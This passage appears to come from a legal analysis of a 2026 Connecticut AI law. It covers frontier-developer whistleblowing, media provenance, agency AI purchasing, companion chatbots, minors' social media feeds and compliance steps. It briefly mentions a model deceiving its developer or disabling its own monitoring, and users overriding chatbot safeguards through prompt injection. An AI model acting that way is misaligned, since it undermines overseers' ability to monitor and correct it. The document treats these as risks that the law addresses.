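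- a model deceiving its developer in a way that undermines control or monitoring and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke deception

A security engineer who guards model weights is a covered employee, but a salesperson who sees an alarming test result is not. The engineer must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's actions create a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. A researcher who reports that a model has switched off its own monitoring must therefore connect that to harm on the scale the act describes.

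The act's protection for general whistleblowing applies to every employee of every frontier developer, while its protection for reports of catastrophic risk applies only to covered employees. Ogletree Deakins misstated both rules, describing the first as limited to covered employees of large developers and the second as extending to "any employee".

### A ban on policies that allow retaliation

Section 2 bans rules, policies and contracts that allow retaliation, as Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in May. Most summaries describe it as a ban on retaliation itself. The difference could matter if an engineer tells her manager that a model gives expert help with nerve agents, and the manager then fires her without citing any policy. Section 2 does not expressly prohibit the firing, though the Attorney General could argue that the firing enforced an unwritten policy.

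The general whistleblower law prohibits firing an employee for a protected report, so the engineer would be in a stronger position if she had also reported a suspected violation of law to a public agency.

That law also lets employees sue. According to FindLaw's *Connecticut General Statutes Title 31. Labor § 31-51m*, the court may award attorney's fees to whichever side wins. CBIA said lawmakers had excluded private suits from the frontier-developer rules. Section 2 creates no new right to sue, but it leaves the existing one in place because its remedies are "in addition to" others available by law.

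The Attorney General can seek an injunction in addition to the penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. A court cannot suspend the injunction during an appeal, so a developer ordered to drop a clause from its employment contracts would have to comply while it appealed.

### Notices to staff and the anonymous channel

Since October 1, 2026, every frontier developer has had to tell its covered employees about their rights in one of two ways. It can keep a notice posted in each workplace, give the same notice to new covered employees and send it periodically to those who work remotely. Or it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and have them acknowledge it.

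A developer that chose the yearly notice would find it hard to show that it was complying if it had told its staff nothing by November 2026, because the duty to provide "clear notice" had already begun. It might still argue that it had until September 30, 2027, to send the first notice.

The act does not limit the notice to people who work in Connecticut. A court might hesitate to apply the requirement to an engineer in San Francisco who has never worked in the state, but a developer could easily send everyone the same notice.

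Large frontier developers must also have an anonymous reporting process by January 1, 2027. The $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer applies to the last completed calendar year, which on that date is 2026. A developer that earned $300 million in 2025 and $900 million in 2026 therefore becomes large on the day the process is due and should have it ready by then.

The process must let covered employees report activities that they believe in good faith pose a catastrophic danger. Section 2 protects them from retaliation only if they meet the higher standard of "reasonable cause," so an employee could submit a valid report and still not be protected.

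The company must keep each person who files a report updated on the investigation and its response. A suggestion box wouldn't work because the company couldn't reply. An online system that gives each person a case number and password would allow updates without revealing a name. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and updates with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in a report.

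### What California and New York already require

Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation*, an August 27 comparison of state laws, found that Connecticut's whistleblower rules are largely the same as those in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. A developer that already has a notice and a reporting process for California can probably adapt them by adding the rights in Connecticut's law and checking where the wording differs.

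California's law and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act use the same thresholds as Connecticut's but require much more. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send summaries of their risk assessments to the government. All frontier developers must publish a report on each model's intended uses and restrictions. Connecticut requires no public disclosure from frontier developers.

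Connecticut's main addition is a second state official who can act against a developer's employment policies. CBIA objected that separate AI rules would duplicate the state's existing whistleblower law and cause confusion. The two do overlap on reports of illegal conduct to the authorities. But the existing law does not clearly protect an employee who warns a manager about a danger that breaks no law, and section 2 was written for that situation.

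### Makers of image, audio and video generators

Section 15 applies to companies that produce an image, audio or video generator with more than one million users a month, if consumers can use it for personal purposes. Unlike the rule on AI subscriptions, it covers free products too. Plausible examples include OpenAI, Google, Adobe, Canva and the makers of popular voice and music generators.

These companies must include provenance data in any image, audio or video that their systems create or materially alter. Provenance data shows where a file came from or how it has changed. It can be in the file's metadata or in the content, for example as an invisible watermark.

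Replacing a photo's background is a material alteration, but brightening or resizing the photo is not. The act also lists cropping as a minor change, but only when it doesn't significantly affect the photo's meaning. Using an AI system to crop one of two people out of a photo could still count as material.

The data must let a consumer assess whether the company's system made or altered the content. A watermark that only the company can detect would not meet this requirement unless the company also gave the public a way to check for it. The act does not require a visible label, and the data need not identify the user or reveal trade secrets.

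Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026), a June 1 alert, gives October 1, 2027, as the start date for this duty, so a company that relied on it would comply a year late. The alert also describes a mandatory cure period, which the act does not contain.

### The C2PA standard and the limit of what is reasonable

Companies must use "commercially and technically reasonable methods" to make the data difficult to remove or tamper with. The act names one such method, the standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

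Under the C2PA standard, an image generator attaches to each file a record of which tool made it and whether AI was involved. The generator calculates a digital fingerprint of the image, adds it to the record and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can use free software to check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the image. If someone has changed either the image or the record, the check fails.

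This makes tampering easy to detect but does little to stop people from removing the record. A screenshot produces a new file without it, and many websites delete metadata when users upload pictures. A watermark in the image is more likely to survive, so using both the record and a watermark is the strongest way to meet the duty.

It isn't clear whether companies must use the C2PA standard. Sidley's *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation* (2026) treats it as an example of a reasonable method. But the act requires companies to use reasonable methods "including, but not limited to," the standard, which could mean that C2PA must be one of them. A company that relied entirely on its own watermark would have to argue that C2PA is optional.

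The act doesn't define "commercially and technically reasonable" either. The maker of an ordinary image generator would struggle to argue that C2PA is unreasonable, because the act lists it as a reasonable method. The maker of a tool that changes a caller's voice during a live phone call has a better argument, because there is no file to hold the record.

### A company that licenses a generator

Suppose a company called Tarnwell makes an image generator and offers it in an app with three million monthly users. Tarnwell also licenses the generator to Quillpost, a greeting card seller, which adds it unchanged to its website. Two million people a month use it there to design cards.

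Tarnwell must include provenance data when someone makes an image in its app. Quillpost probably has no such duty for images made on its website, because it did not create, code or produce the generator. That would change if Quillpost built its own image editor around the generator. Retraining the generator on its card designs would also weaken its argument that it has no duty.

Tarnwell may not have to mark the Quillpost images either, because section 15 does not apply to "business-to-business use, sale, licensing or distribution" of a system. The Attorney General could reply that the person designing a birthday card is a consumer, even though the license is between businesses. Tarnwell has the better argument on the wording, since the exemption covers licensing and distribution as well as use. This would be odd, because the same generator could produce a marked image in one place and an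 unmarked one in another. Tarnwell could avoid the dispute by leaving the marking on for licensees.

Licensing also complicates the user count. If Tarnwell's own app had only 600,000 users and Quillpost's website had 700,000, the system would have up to 1.3 million users. The act counts users of the system, which suggests that both groups count. Tarnwell could argue that the business-to-business exemption removes Quillpost's users from the total, but the exemption does not mention how users are counted.

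### How the media rules compare with California's

Davis Polk compared section 15 with similar laws in California, Utah and Washington, and found California's AI Transparency Act the most demanding. The comparison includes no New York law on provenance data.

| | Connecticut | California |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the hidden data | Enough for a consumer to assess whether the company's system made or altered the content | Company name, system name and version, time and date, and a unique identifier |
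| Visible label | Not required | The company must offer users the option |
| Free detection tool | Not required | Required |
| Resistance to removal | Difficult to remove, using reasonable methods | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove |

A company that meets California's rules for all its American users has probably done most of what Connecticut requires. A company that marks files only for users in California has to extend the marking to users in Connecticut, and should also check that the marking uses the C2PA standard, which section 15 names. Davis Polk advised companies that operate in several states to check their marking method against all the laws together.

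### Suppliers to state agencies

Under section 38, state agencies and entities acting on their behalf must follow state policies when they use AI to deliver public benefits or in functions that materially affect people's rights, safety or welfare.

The act does not define "acting on behalf of". A company that answers calls about food benefits for the state and uses AI to decide which cases are urgent fits the phrase well. A company that sells a state agency a word processor does not, because the agency uses the product itself. Section 38 still affects the seller, since an agency may buy AI only if using it complies with the state's policies.

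The State of Connecticut's *AI Inventory* shows which suppliers this could affect. It lists 28 systems, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Grammarly and Canva. Others are closer to decisions about individuals:

- a Microsoft search tool that the Labor Department uses to analyze unemployment claims
- Kelmar's software, which looks for fraud in claims submitted to the state treasurer's office
- Cambium's software, which scores students' written answers, although teachers can override the scores

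The inventory marks only CrowdStrike's cybersecurity software as making or supporting decisions. Section 38 exempts any cybersecurity tool, data analytics tool or system in which AI is "incidental and not determinative". If the quoted phrase applies only to "system", every cybersecurity tool is exempt, but if it applies to the whole list, a security product that depends on AI is not exempt. The second reading is more plausible because exempting all data analytics tools would exclude much of the fraud-detection software that the section seems meant to cover.

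### State policies and contract terms

Much of this was already state policy. Since February 1, 2024, Connecticut law has barred agencies from implementing an AI system without first assessing its impact. The State of Connecticut's *AI Responsible Use Framework* (2024) implements that law and already covers contractors. It requires agencies to include several terms in contracts for AI:

- The vendor agrees to ongoing monitoring and assessment.
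- The product will not cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact.
- The vendor must notify the agency if it later adds AI features to the product.
- The agency can decline to use those features.

The framework sorts systems into four risk tiers. For high-risk systems, a person must keep authority over all consequential decisions. By default, an agency should not deploy a system that poses the most severe risks without full human control, peer review and approval from the state's AI board.

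Approval also applies to a particular use of a product. For example, agencies may use ChatGPT only with publicly available data, according to the State of Connecticut's *Considering AI for Your Agency*. A vendor therefore can't assume that one agency's approval allows another to use the same product for different work.

Section 38 makes compliance with these policies a statutory duty and extends it to more of the government. The 2024 framework only encouraged the courts, the legislature and public universities to follow it. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, section 38 covers all three, so a company that sells AI software to a state university may face these requirements for the first time. The office's list of state agencies does not include towns.

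### Sixty days before deployment

An agency with authority to buy an AI product must complete an impact assessment and send it to the Commissioner of Administrative Services. The act also requires the agency to post the assessment on its own website at least 60 days before deployment, although the legislature's researchers wrote that it goes on the Department of Administrative Services' website.

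For a system due to start on March 1, 2027, the agency must post the assessment by December 31, 2026. The vendor needs to supply its information earlier, since the framework requires the assessment to cover accuracy, privacy, fairness and security. The vendor may carry out the assessment, but the agency remains responsible for it.

Section 38 expressly allows agencies to redact only information that identifies individuals. A vendor should therefore identify any trade secrets before the agency drafts the assessment, and agree on a description that leaves them out.

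The 60-day posting rule may not cover AI that a contractor buys for its own use. If the company that answers calls about food benefits installs a new system to sort cases, the agency has not bought an AI product. The company must still follow the state's policies, including the one requiring an impact assessment, but the posting rule applies only to assessments that an agency completes for its own purchases. An agency could close this gap by requiring contractors to provide an assessment 60 days before they introduce a new system.

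Vendors may also receive questions about products that agencies already use, because the state must update its AI inventory by December 31, 2026. Where practicable, the update must add the date of each system's last impact assessment, its known risks, and whether it can access personal information.

California imposes comparable duties on its agencies. The California Department of Technology's *Summary of Changes to the State Administrative Manual* describes an inventory of high-risk generative AI and a requirement to post training data documentation by January 1, 2026. A vendor that prepared those documents for California can reuse them in Connecticut, but they would not replace an assessment of how a Connecticut agency plans to use the product.

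## Companion chatbots and social platforms used by minors

The act's rules on companion chatbots and social platforms start after October 1, 2026. Sections 4 to 6, which cover chatbots that can keep up a relationship with a user ("AI companions"), start on January 1, 2027. Section 39, which covers platforms that recommend users' posts and videos, starts on January 1, 2028. The Connecticut Attorney General's September notice grouped new AI rules with the October changes, but *New AI regulation law goes into effect Oct. 1* (Bunnell, 2026) correctly gave the January date for companions.

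*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists Connecticut among 12 states with a companion chatbot law. By September 2026 the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect.

### Which chatbots are companions

The act defines an AI companion as a chatbot that people can talk to in ordinary language, that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", and that is "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". It also lists several exclusions. Ropes & Gray expected many companies to ask first whether their chatbot is a companion.

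A furniture shop's customer-service bot is usually not a companion chatbot under the act, which excludes chatbots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service and does not market as companions. If the shop lets its bot chat about anything, though, a customer could come back every night to talk about a divorce. The shop would then find it harder to rely on the exclusion, because the bot would no longer be used only for customer service.

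A blacksmith in a fantasy game who remembers each player is harder to classify. The act excludes game characters that stick to the game and "cannot" discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or hold a conversation on unrelated topics. That standard is hard for a language model to meet. Garfunkel Wild's *Connecticut Enacts the AI Responsibility and Transparency Act* (2026) warned that users can override a chatbot's safeguards with typed commands, known as prompt injection. If players can easily get the blacksmith to discuss self-harm, the studio may lose the exclusion. A character with a fixed script avoids this problem because its replies are not adaptive.

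Larkspur, the invented general-purpose assistant from the subscription example, is probably a companion if it has a memory and can, for example, remember a user's family and pick up a conversation about a sick parent a week later. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it doesn't matter that Larkspur's maker sells it as a work tool. The maker could argue that remembering facts is not a "relationship", a word the act doesn't define. That argument is stronger for an assistant that remembers only a preferred writing style.

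The bill's history doesn't settle whether the act covers Larkspur. The committee version covered any AI model that simulated human conversation, and DLA Piper wrote in May that it appeared to include every general-purpose chatbot available to consumers. The final act narrowed the definition by adding the relationship requirement. But the committee version also excluded systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research. Larkspur might have qualified for that exclusion, but it probably wouldn't qualify for the final one, because people also use it for personal advice.

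A hypothetical app called Juniper, which advertises "a friend who is always there", would clearly be a companion chatbot, and its maker would have to comply even if the app had only 50 users in Connecticut.

Other exclusions cover certain smart speakers, narrow classroom tools and health care systems. A medication-reminder app qualifies for the health care exclusion only if it has no human-like features, so adding a cartoon nurse could make the act apply to it. A separate exclusion covers narrow, task-specific tools, unless their main function is to discuss mental health.

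### Companies that supply the underlying model

If Juniper's maker licenses its language model from a larger AI company, the maker has the duties of an operator and the supplier does not. The act excludes a supplier "to the extent" that it does not "solely determine" how the model reaches end users, including the use case and the interface. Here, Juniper's maker chose the personality and designed the app. If the supplier also runs its own assistant, it may still be an operator for that product.

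The word "solely" protects suppliers well. If the two companies designed Juniper's personality together, the supplier could still claim the exclusion because it did not determine that personality alone.

Juniper's maker might try the same argument, that it provides a system to "another individual", its user, who decides what to talk about. But the exclusion distinguishes the person who receives a model from the "end users" who interact with it, which suggests that it protects companies further up the supply chain. On the maker's reading, a companion might have no responsible operator.

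### The crisis protocol

Every companion must have a protocol for users at risk, whatever their age. The protocol must use "evidence-based methods" to detect messages that clearly indicate a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence, and must prevent the companion from encouraging any of these.

Suppose an adult tells Juniper on January 5 that he wants to end his life. Juniper must refer him to suitable mental health resources, including the 988 suicide prevention line. If he writes something similar on February 20, Juniper must refer him to mental health services in a way consistent with "clinical best practices and expertise". Davis Polk found no second step like this in the California or New York laws.

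The act sets no time limit between the two messages, so Juniper's maker needs some record of earlier referrals. It also doesn't explain how the second referral must differ from the first. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that the act defines neither "evidence-based methods" nor "clinical best practices". Repeating the same phone number would be hard to defend, but a second response that a clinician had written or approved would be easier to justify.

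The act defines a "mental health service" as a service "provided by an operator". Read literally, this might require Juniper's maker to refer users to its own treatment. That is almost certainly a drafting mistake, and referring users to outside professionals is the sensible way to comply.

The operator must post the protocol prominently on its website, so journalists and competitors will be able to check from January whether a companion has one, but not whether it works.

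### Telling users that they are talking to AI

An operator must take reasonable measures to stop its companion chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks. The act makes no exception for role-play. If a user asks the chatbot to play a ship's captain and then sincerely asks whether a person is typing, the chatbot should drop the role and answer truthfully.

A separate notice is necessary only if the companion would lead a reasonable person to believe that they were talking to a human. The operator can display a written label throughout the conversation. Otherwise it must give a written or spoken notice at the start of the first conversation in any 24-hour period, and then repeat it during continuous use:

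- at least once an hour for users under 18
- at least once every three hours for adults

A 16-year-old who talks to Juniper from 7 p.m. to 10 p.m. would get notices at about 7, 8 and 9. An adult would get one at 7 and wouldn't need another until about 10. The act doesn't explain whether a 20-minute break restarts the interval. A permanent label avoids that question, and the operator doesn't have to know the user's age to use one.

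California and New York generally use a three-hour interval between reminders, according to Davis Polk's comparison, so an operator that copies its settings from either state would remind minors too rarely in Connecticut. The Future of Privacy Forum thought operators might use Connecticut's one-hour interval for everyone.

### When a user may be under 18

An operator has further duties if it "knows, or has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. For example, if a Juniper user gives an adult birth date but later mentions her ninth-grade teacher and her mother's rule about phones at bedtime, Juniper's maker has reason to believe that she is a minor.

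The act partly protects operators that mistake a minor for an adult. An operator doesn't break the rules on harmful conduct if, before providing the companion, it had reason to believe the user was an adult. Juniper's maker could cite the user's false birth date. The Attorney General could reply that the maker provides the companion again each time she opens the app, and that by then it had better evidence of her age. Treating her as a minor once the signs are clear is safer than relying on a birth date. The protection doesn't cover the duty to offer parental tools.

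For minors, the operator must have measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the companion from:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, disordered eating or illegal use of alcohol or drugs
- discouraging the minor from seeking help from a professional or a suitable adult
- having romantic or sexually explicit interactions
- using manipulative techniques to prolong a conversation

The act lists many such techniques. For example, Juniper may not tell a 15-year-old who tries to log off that it will be lonely without her, because that simulates distress to keep her talking. It also may not praise her excessively, urge her to keep secrets from her parents, or suggest that she must buy something to keep the relationship going. The act covers only techniques "intended to extend interaction", so a single warm compliment is probably allowed.

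DLA Piper warned that the committee version might work as a ban on chatbots for minors. That version barred operators from giving minors a companion chatbot if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot was capable of the listed harms, and almost any language model might be capable of them. The final act instead requires preventive measures, so an operator with good safeguards can serve minors even if one conversation turns out to be harmful. Davis Polk's summary of the signed act still gives the old test, which would overstate the legal risk to operators.

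The act refers to "industry standards" but names none, so it is hard to tell which apply. An operator could compare its safeguards with those of its main competitors, but that is weak protection if safeguards are poor across the industry.

The committee version required peer-reviewed clinical trials and supervision by a licensed professional for companions that offer therapy to minors, but the final act requires neither. A companion designed to provide mental health services may offer them to minors if its developers follow clinical best practices and make clear who is accountable for harm. It must also tell the minor at the start of each conversation that it is not a licensed professional, and its maker may not market it as a substitute for one. Its functions, limits and privacy policies must be easy for the minor and any treating professional to find.

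Operators must also give minors and their parents tools to manage screen time and account settings.

### Which social platforms section 39 covers

Section 39 applies to a website or app if recommending, selecting or prioritizing its users' text, images or video is a significant part of its service. It excludes platforms that mainly help people sell goods, and some that schools use under contract.

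Davis Polk noted that New York's rules exempt most platforms with fewer than 5 million monthly users or fewer than 20,000 monthly users who are minors. A local video-sharing site with 8,000 users would be too small for New York's law but not for Connecticut's.

The definition of a covered platform doesn't require personalization. A hobby forum that puts the most popular posts first "prioritizes" them, even though every visitor sees them in the same order. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research described covered platforms as ones that use information about the user or device, which would exclude the forum. The General Assembly's final text applies that test only to the limits on feeds. On a literal reading, the forum could keep its order but would still have to show the act's health warnings.

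### Age checks and personalized feeds

A platform may not show someone a feed based on information about them or their device until it has used "commercially reasonable and technically feasible methods" to determine that they are an adult. If the user is a minor, the platform must first get a parent's verifiable consent.

A platform that never checks users' ages cannot defend itself under the feed rule by saying it knew of no minors, so Ropes & Gray's description of the rule as covering "known minor users" is too narrow. If a platform makes a reasonable attempt to determine a user's age and still can't tell, it may treat the user as an adult under the rule, unless it actually knows the user is a minor.

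The act doesn't list acceptable methods for checking age. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that California and New York authorize agencies to write rules on age checks, but Connecticut does not. Immediately after attempting an age check, the platform must delete the information it collected, unless another law requires the platform to keep it.

Suppose a 15-year-old in New Haven uses a video app without her parents' consent. The app can show her search results, private messages and videos from creators she has subscribed to, but it can't choose videos for her based on her viewing history. It also can't charge her more or remove other features because she doesn't have the personalized feed, unless it must do so to comply with the law.

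### Time limits, warnings and annual reports

If her parents consent, the personalized feed is still limited to one hour a day by default. A parent can set a different limit. The rest of the app, including search and messages, has no time limit.

A covered platform may notify a minor about recommended videos only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. Eastern time, unless a parent agrees to other hours. A friend's private message can still arrive at 10 p.m. By default, strangers can't see a minor's posts or message them, and minors can't see content that breaks the platform's own standards, so a platform with stricter standards must hide more from them.

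The app must also display a warning that attributes concerns about social media and young people's mental health to the US Surgeon General. The first warning each day must fill at least 75% of the screen for 30 seconds, and the user can't dismiss it. A smaller warning, which the user can close, appears after three hours of use in a day and after each further hour.

The platform can skip the warning only for users it has "reasonably determined" are not minors, which is a stricter standard than the feed rule. If an age check is inconclusive, the platform may show a personalized feed but must still show the warning.

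Platforms must publish a report by March 1 each year covering the previous calendar year. It must give the number of Connecticut users, the share with parental consent, the share with the default settings on or off, and average daily use by age and hour of day. The first report, due March 1, 2028, covers 2027, before any of the other duties in section 39 begin. A platform could report that nobody had yet given consent, but it can't reconstruct hourly usage it never recorded. Platforms should therefore start recording usage by age and hour in January 2027 unless the Attorney General, who decides the form of the report, excuses them.

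### Who can sue

The three sections differ on who can enforce them.

| Section | Limits enforcement to the Attorney General | Expressly excludes private suits |
|---|---|---|
| 5: companions, all users | Yes | Yes |
| 6: companions, minors | Yes | No |
| 39: social platforms | No | No |

A parent who wanted to sue Juniper's maker under section 6 could point out that section 5 contains both limits, and that the second would be unnecessary if the first were enough. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research also mentioned the ban only in connection with the duties owed to all users.

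The better argument is that the parent cannot sue. The committee version expressly let users and parents sue over harm to minors, and the Senate removed that right. It would be odd for the legislature to delete a clear right to sue and then restore it by omission. The Future of Privacy Forum and Davis Polk both read the companion rules as excluding private suits.

Both agree that individuals can sue over section 39, but winning damages may be difficult. Connecticut's unfair trade practices law requires a private plaintiff to show an "ascertainable loss of money or property", and a teenager who saw too many recommended videos on a free app may not have lost any money. A family that paid for a subscription would have a stronger claim.

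### What operators had done by fall 2026

Garfunkel Wild advised companies in June to check whether their chatbots would be ready for January. Ropes & Gray told clients focused on workplace AI that chatbots could wait until they had reviewed their hiring tools. That order makes sense for an ordinary employer but not for a companion chatbot operator, whose duties begin nine months before the main hiring duties.

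This advice doesn't show what any operator did. Companies with users in California or New York already needed a crisis protocol and disclosures there, so some probably had much of what Connecticut requires. They may have to change these measures again soon. In October, New York adopted wider limits on how companion chatbots behave with children, according to the Associated Press article *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

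### Court challenges to similar laws

Courts have blocked several state laws that resemble parts of section 39, mostly after suits by NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies. Of those parts, the warning screen looks most vulnerable to a legal challenge. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) reported that in November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law requiring social media platforms to tell minors about health effects. The judge found that the law probably violated the First Amendment. NetChoice has since challenged warning laws in Minnesota, California and New York. It argues that New York's law forces companies "to speak the state's preferred message", according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

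The one-hour default is also at risk of being blocked in court. In February 2026, a judge blocked Virginia's limits on minors' social media use (Bissell, *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors*). The Future of Privacy Forum considers Virginia's limit comparable to Connecticut's.

Rulings on age checks and parental consent are more mixed. A judge blocked Louisiana's law, which required parental consent for accounts held by children under 16, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Louisiana Social Media Parental Consent Law*. But in August 2025 the US Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-check and consent law while the case against it continued. Connecticut's rule is milder than Louisiana's in one respect, because it requires parental consent only for the personalized feed, not for opening an account.

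The closest test may come from New York, whose SAFE for Kids Act also restricts personalized feeds. Dickerson (2026) reported on November 25, in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*, that NetChoice has sued to block it. New York, Vermont and Connecticut are in the same federal appeals circuit, so an appeals ruling on New York's or Vermont's law would bind federal trial judges in Connecticut, unlike the rulings from Colorado, Virginia and Louisiana.

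NetChoice's website listed 27 cases, none of them against Connecticut, when the group announced its suit over New York's warning law on November 13 (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). That may be only because section 39 is still more than a year away. Even if a challenge succeeded, a court could strike down the warning and leave the age checks in place.

These cases concern social media, so they give companion operators little reason to delay. DLA Piper had questioned a ban on companions that put a minor's beliefs ahead of "factual accuracy", which seemed open to a free-speech challenge, but the final act omits it. Federal preemption is also less likely to help companion operators than businesses covered by other parts of the act. Ropes & Gray noted that the White House's March 2026 proposal to override some state AI laws would leave states free to protect children.

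## What lawyers advised and what companies did before October 1

Law firms published most of their advice on the act between May and August 2026, mostly for employers. But Mintz told employers in June that the "most operationally intensive obligations" would not begin until October 2027. The companies with the most to do by October 1, 2026, were makers of popular media generators and developers of the largest AI models. Fisher Phillips gave each of these groups one bullet point in its May 27 alert, and the start date it listed for the duty to mark AI-made media was a year too late.

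### Five questions, in order

Each area of the act has its own timeline, with dates from October 2026 to January 2028, as WilmerHale's *What Companies Should Know About Connecticut’s New Omnibus AI Law* (2026) pointed out on June 4. Burns and Pitcher (2026), in *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Law*, advised businesses on June 30 to work out which obligations apply to them and when. Taken together, the alerts imply five questions for each part of the act:

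1. Does the business have the connection to Connecticut that this part requires?
2. What is its role: employer, developer, seller, operator or state contractor?
3. What does the product do, and how does the business use it?
4. Does this part have a size threshold, and does the business meet it?
5. When does the duty begin?

The date comes last because the act's section headings can be misleading. The headings for the hiring-tool rules, for example, give a date a year before the duties apply. The threshold comes after the product because each threshold applies to one kind of product or event, and a company's total headcount or revenue rarely determines whether a rule applies.

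### A retailer with 400 staff

Suppose a home-furnishings retailer, Fernhill, has 400 staff in Connecticut. It uses a vendor's software to rank résumés, and a chatbot on its website answers questions about deliveries and returns. It also sells an app for $5 a month. Customers upload a photo of a room, and the app redraws it with new furniture. The app has 30,000 monthly users and runs on an image generator that Fernhill licenses from an AI company.

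Fernhill has every connection to Connecticut that the act uses, through its shops, staff and customers. The act applies to it as an employer, a chatbot provider and a subscription seller. It does not train large models or work for a state agency, so it can skip the parts of the act on those activities. If it retrained the ranker on its own past hires, it might also become a developer, because the act includes anyone who "intentionally and substantially modifies" a hiring tool. Fernhill would then have to write some of the documentation it now expects from its vendor.

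The ranker is a covered hiring tool if recruiters use its scores to choose whom to interview. The companion rules don't cover the chatbot as long as it handles only customer service. Ropes & Gray's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law Covering Employment, Healthcare and Online Safety* (2026) also concluded that business-support chatbots are excluded. The disclosure that Burns and Pitcher described applies only to AI companions, but Fernhill could think it covers the chatbot because they wrote of transparency duties for "businesses that deploy AI systems when interacting with consumers".

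The app generates images, so Fernhill has to check the rules on AI subscriptions and AI-made media. The act's original subscription rule, section 1, would have covered any paid AI app, but HB 5222 repealed it in June and replaced it with section 46. Section 46 and the media rules apply only to a company that produces a generative system with more than one million monthly users. Fernhill produced the app, which has only 30,000 users. The licensed generator may have millions of users, but Fernhill did not produce it. Fernhill therefore has no duty under section 46 or the media rules, whether "system" means the app or the generator.

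The number of staff matters only for layoffs. Even if 140 of Fernhill's 400 employees average under 20 hours a week, the other 260 put it above the federal threshold of 100.

| What Fernhill has | On October 1, 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé ranker | Fernhill cannot use the ranker as a defense to a discrimination complaint | Written notice to applicants from October 1, 2027 |
| Service chatbot | No duty | No duty while it is limited to customer service |
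| Paid app | No duty after the repeal of section 1 | No duty at its present size and with its present features |
| More than 100 full-time workers | Must answer the AI question if it files a federal layoff notice | Same duty |

Section 1 would have required a notice to the app's subscribers, but it was repealed. That left Fernhill with nothing to file or post on October 1 unless it was planning a large layoff.

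If Fernhill added a feature that let customers share pictures of their rooms and recommended the most popular ones, its app might become a social platform under section 39, which takes effect on January 1, 2028, and has no minimum number of users. The section excludes platforms that primarily help people sell goods. Fernhill could claim that exclusion if the app mainly led customers to its furniture, but less easily if people paid for the app as a design tool.

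### What each first step was for

In their alerts, lawyers recommended similar first steps. Fisher Phillips advised employers to inventory their tools, review vendor contracts, test for bias and update their layoff procedure. Nixon Peabody (2026) added notice templates. In *Connecticut Enacts New AI Transparency Requirements for Employers*, Zelman advised employers to adopt procedures to ensure that applicants and workers receive the notices, which in practice means making someone responsible for each duty.

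The steps served different dates, and some mattered more to AI companies than to employers.

| First step | Use on October 1, 2026 | Use for later duties |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI tools | Finding out whether any October rule applied | Identifying the hiring tools that will need notices in 2027 |
| An owner for each duty | Layoff disclosures, media marking and whistleblower notices | Hiring notices and companion safeguards |
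| Vendor contract review | Little for most employers; more for state contractors | Getting the information for hiring notices |
| Layoff-notice procedure | Required disclosure for employers that file federal notices | Same duty |
| Draft notices | Notices to subscribers and to frontier developers' staff | Hiring notices |
| Bias testing | Optional evidence in discrimination cases | Same use |

*On Notice*, a June 1 article in the Hartford Business Journal (Jones, 2026), quoted Russell Anderson, a privacy lawyer at Pullman & Comley. He was urging clients to quickly list their AI platforms, policies and procedures, and to keep written proof that they comply, which could include new employee handbooks and vendor policies.

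A useful inventory records each tool's name and vendor, what it does with personal data, and who acts on the result. Fernhill's would start with the ranker, the chatbot and the app. Fernhill should also ask managers whether they use general-purpose chatbots to compare applicants or write appraisals, because the company may not have bought those tools and would not find them in its contracts.

Putting a specific person in charge of a duty matters most when an event triggers it, because the company can't mark the date in advance. Someone at Fernhill should watch the app's features and user numbers. Someone else should add the AI question to the layoff checklist, which the company could need at short notice. Giella reported that announced U.S. job cuts rose 71% from October to November 2026, to more than 75,000.

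**Vendor contracts.** Fisher Phillips advised employers to start negotiating with vendors over who will send the hiring notices, and to confirm that vendors can supply the necessary information. Jones noted that small businesses may lack the technical knowledge or resources to hold vendors accountable. Fernhill probably can't rewrite a large vendor's standard contract, but it can ask for the information before it renews. If its contract renews for a year each March, March 2027 is its last renewal before the notices become compulsory.

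Fisher Phillips advised employers to evaluate whether technology contributed to planned layoffs and to document the reasons for whatever they tell the state. This was the last of the firm's four recommended steps and the only one that prepared an ordinary employer for a disclosure required from October 1.

**Draft notices.** Fernhill could leave its notice to applicants until 2027, but a company that sold subscriptions to a popular image generator needed its notice to customers by October 1, 2026. Zelman argued that drafting hiring notices early would make compliance in October 2027 easier.

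Bias testing is optional, but Nixon Peabody advised employers to record their methods, results and any remedial action. CBIA's *New AI Law Creates Employer Compliance Obligations* (2026), a July 28 article by two Robinson+Cole lawyers, recommended regular reviews for bias.

By October 1, Fernhill needed a short inventory and a new line in its layoff checklist. It did not need a subscription notice for its app, because section 46 had replaced section 1. It also had good reason to decide whether to test the ranker, because applicants could already bring discrimination claims.

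### Advice from firms that sell the work

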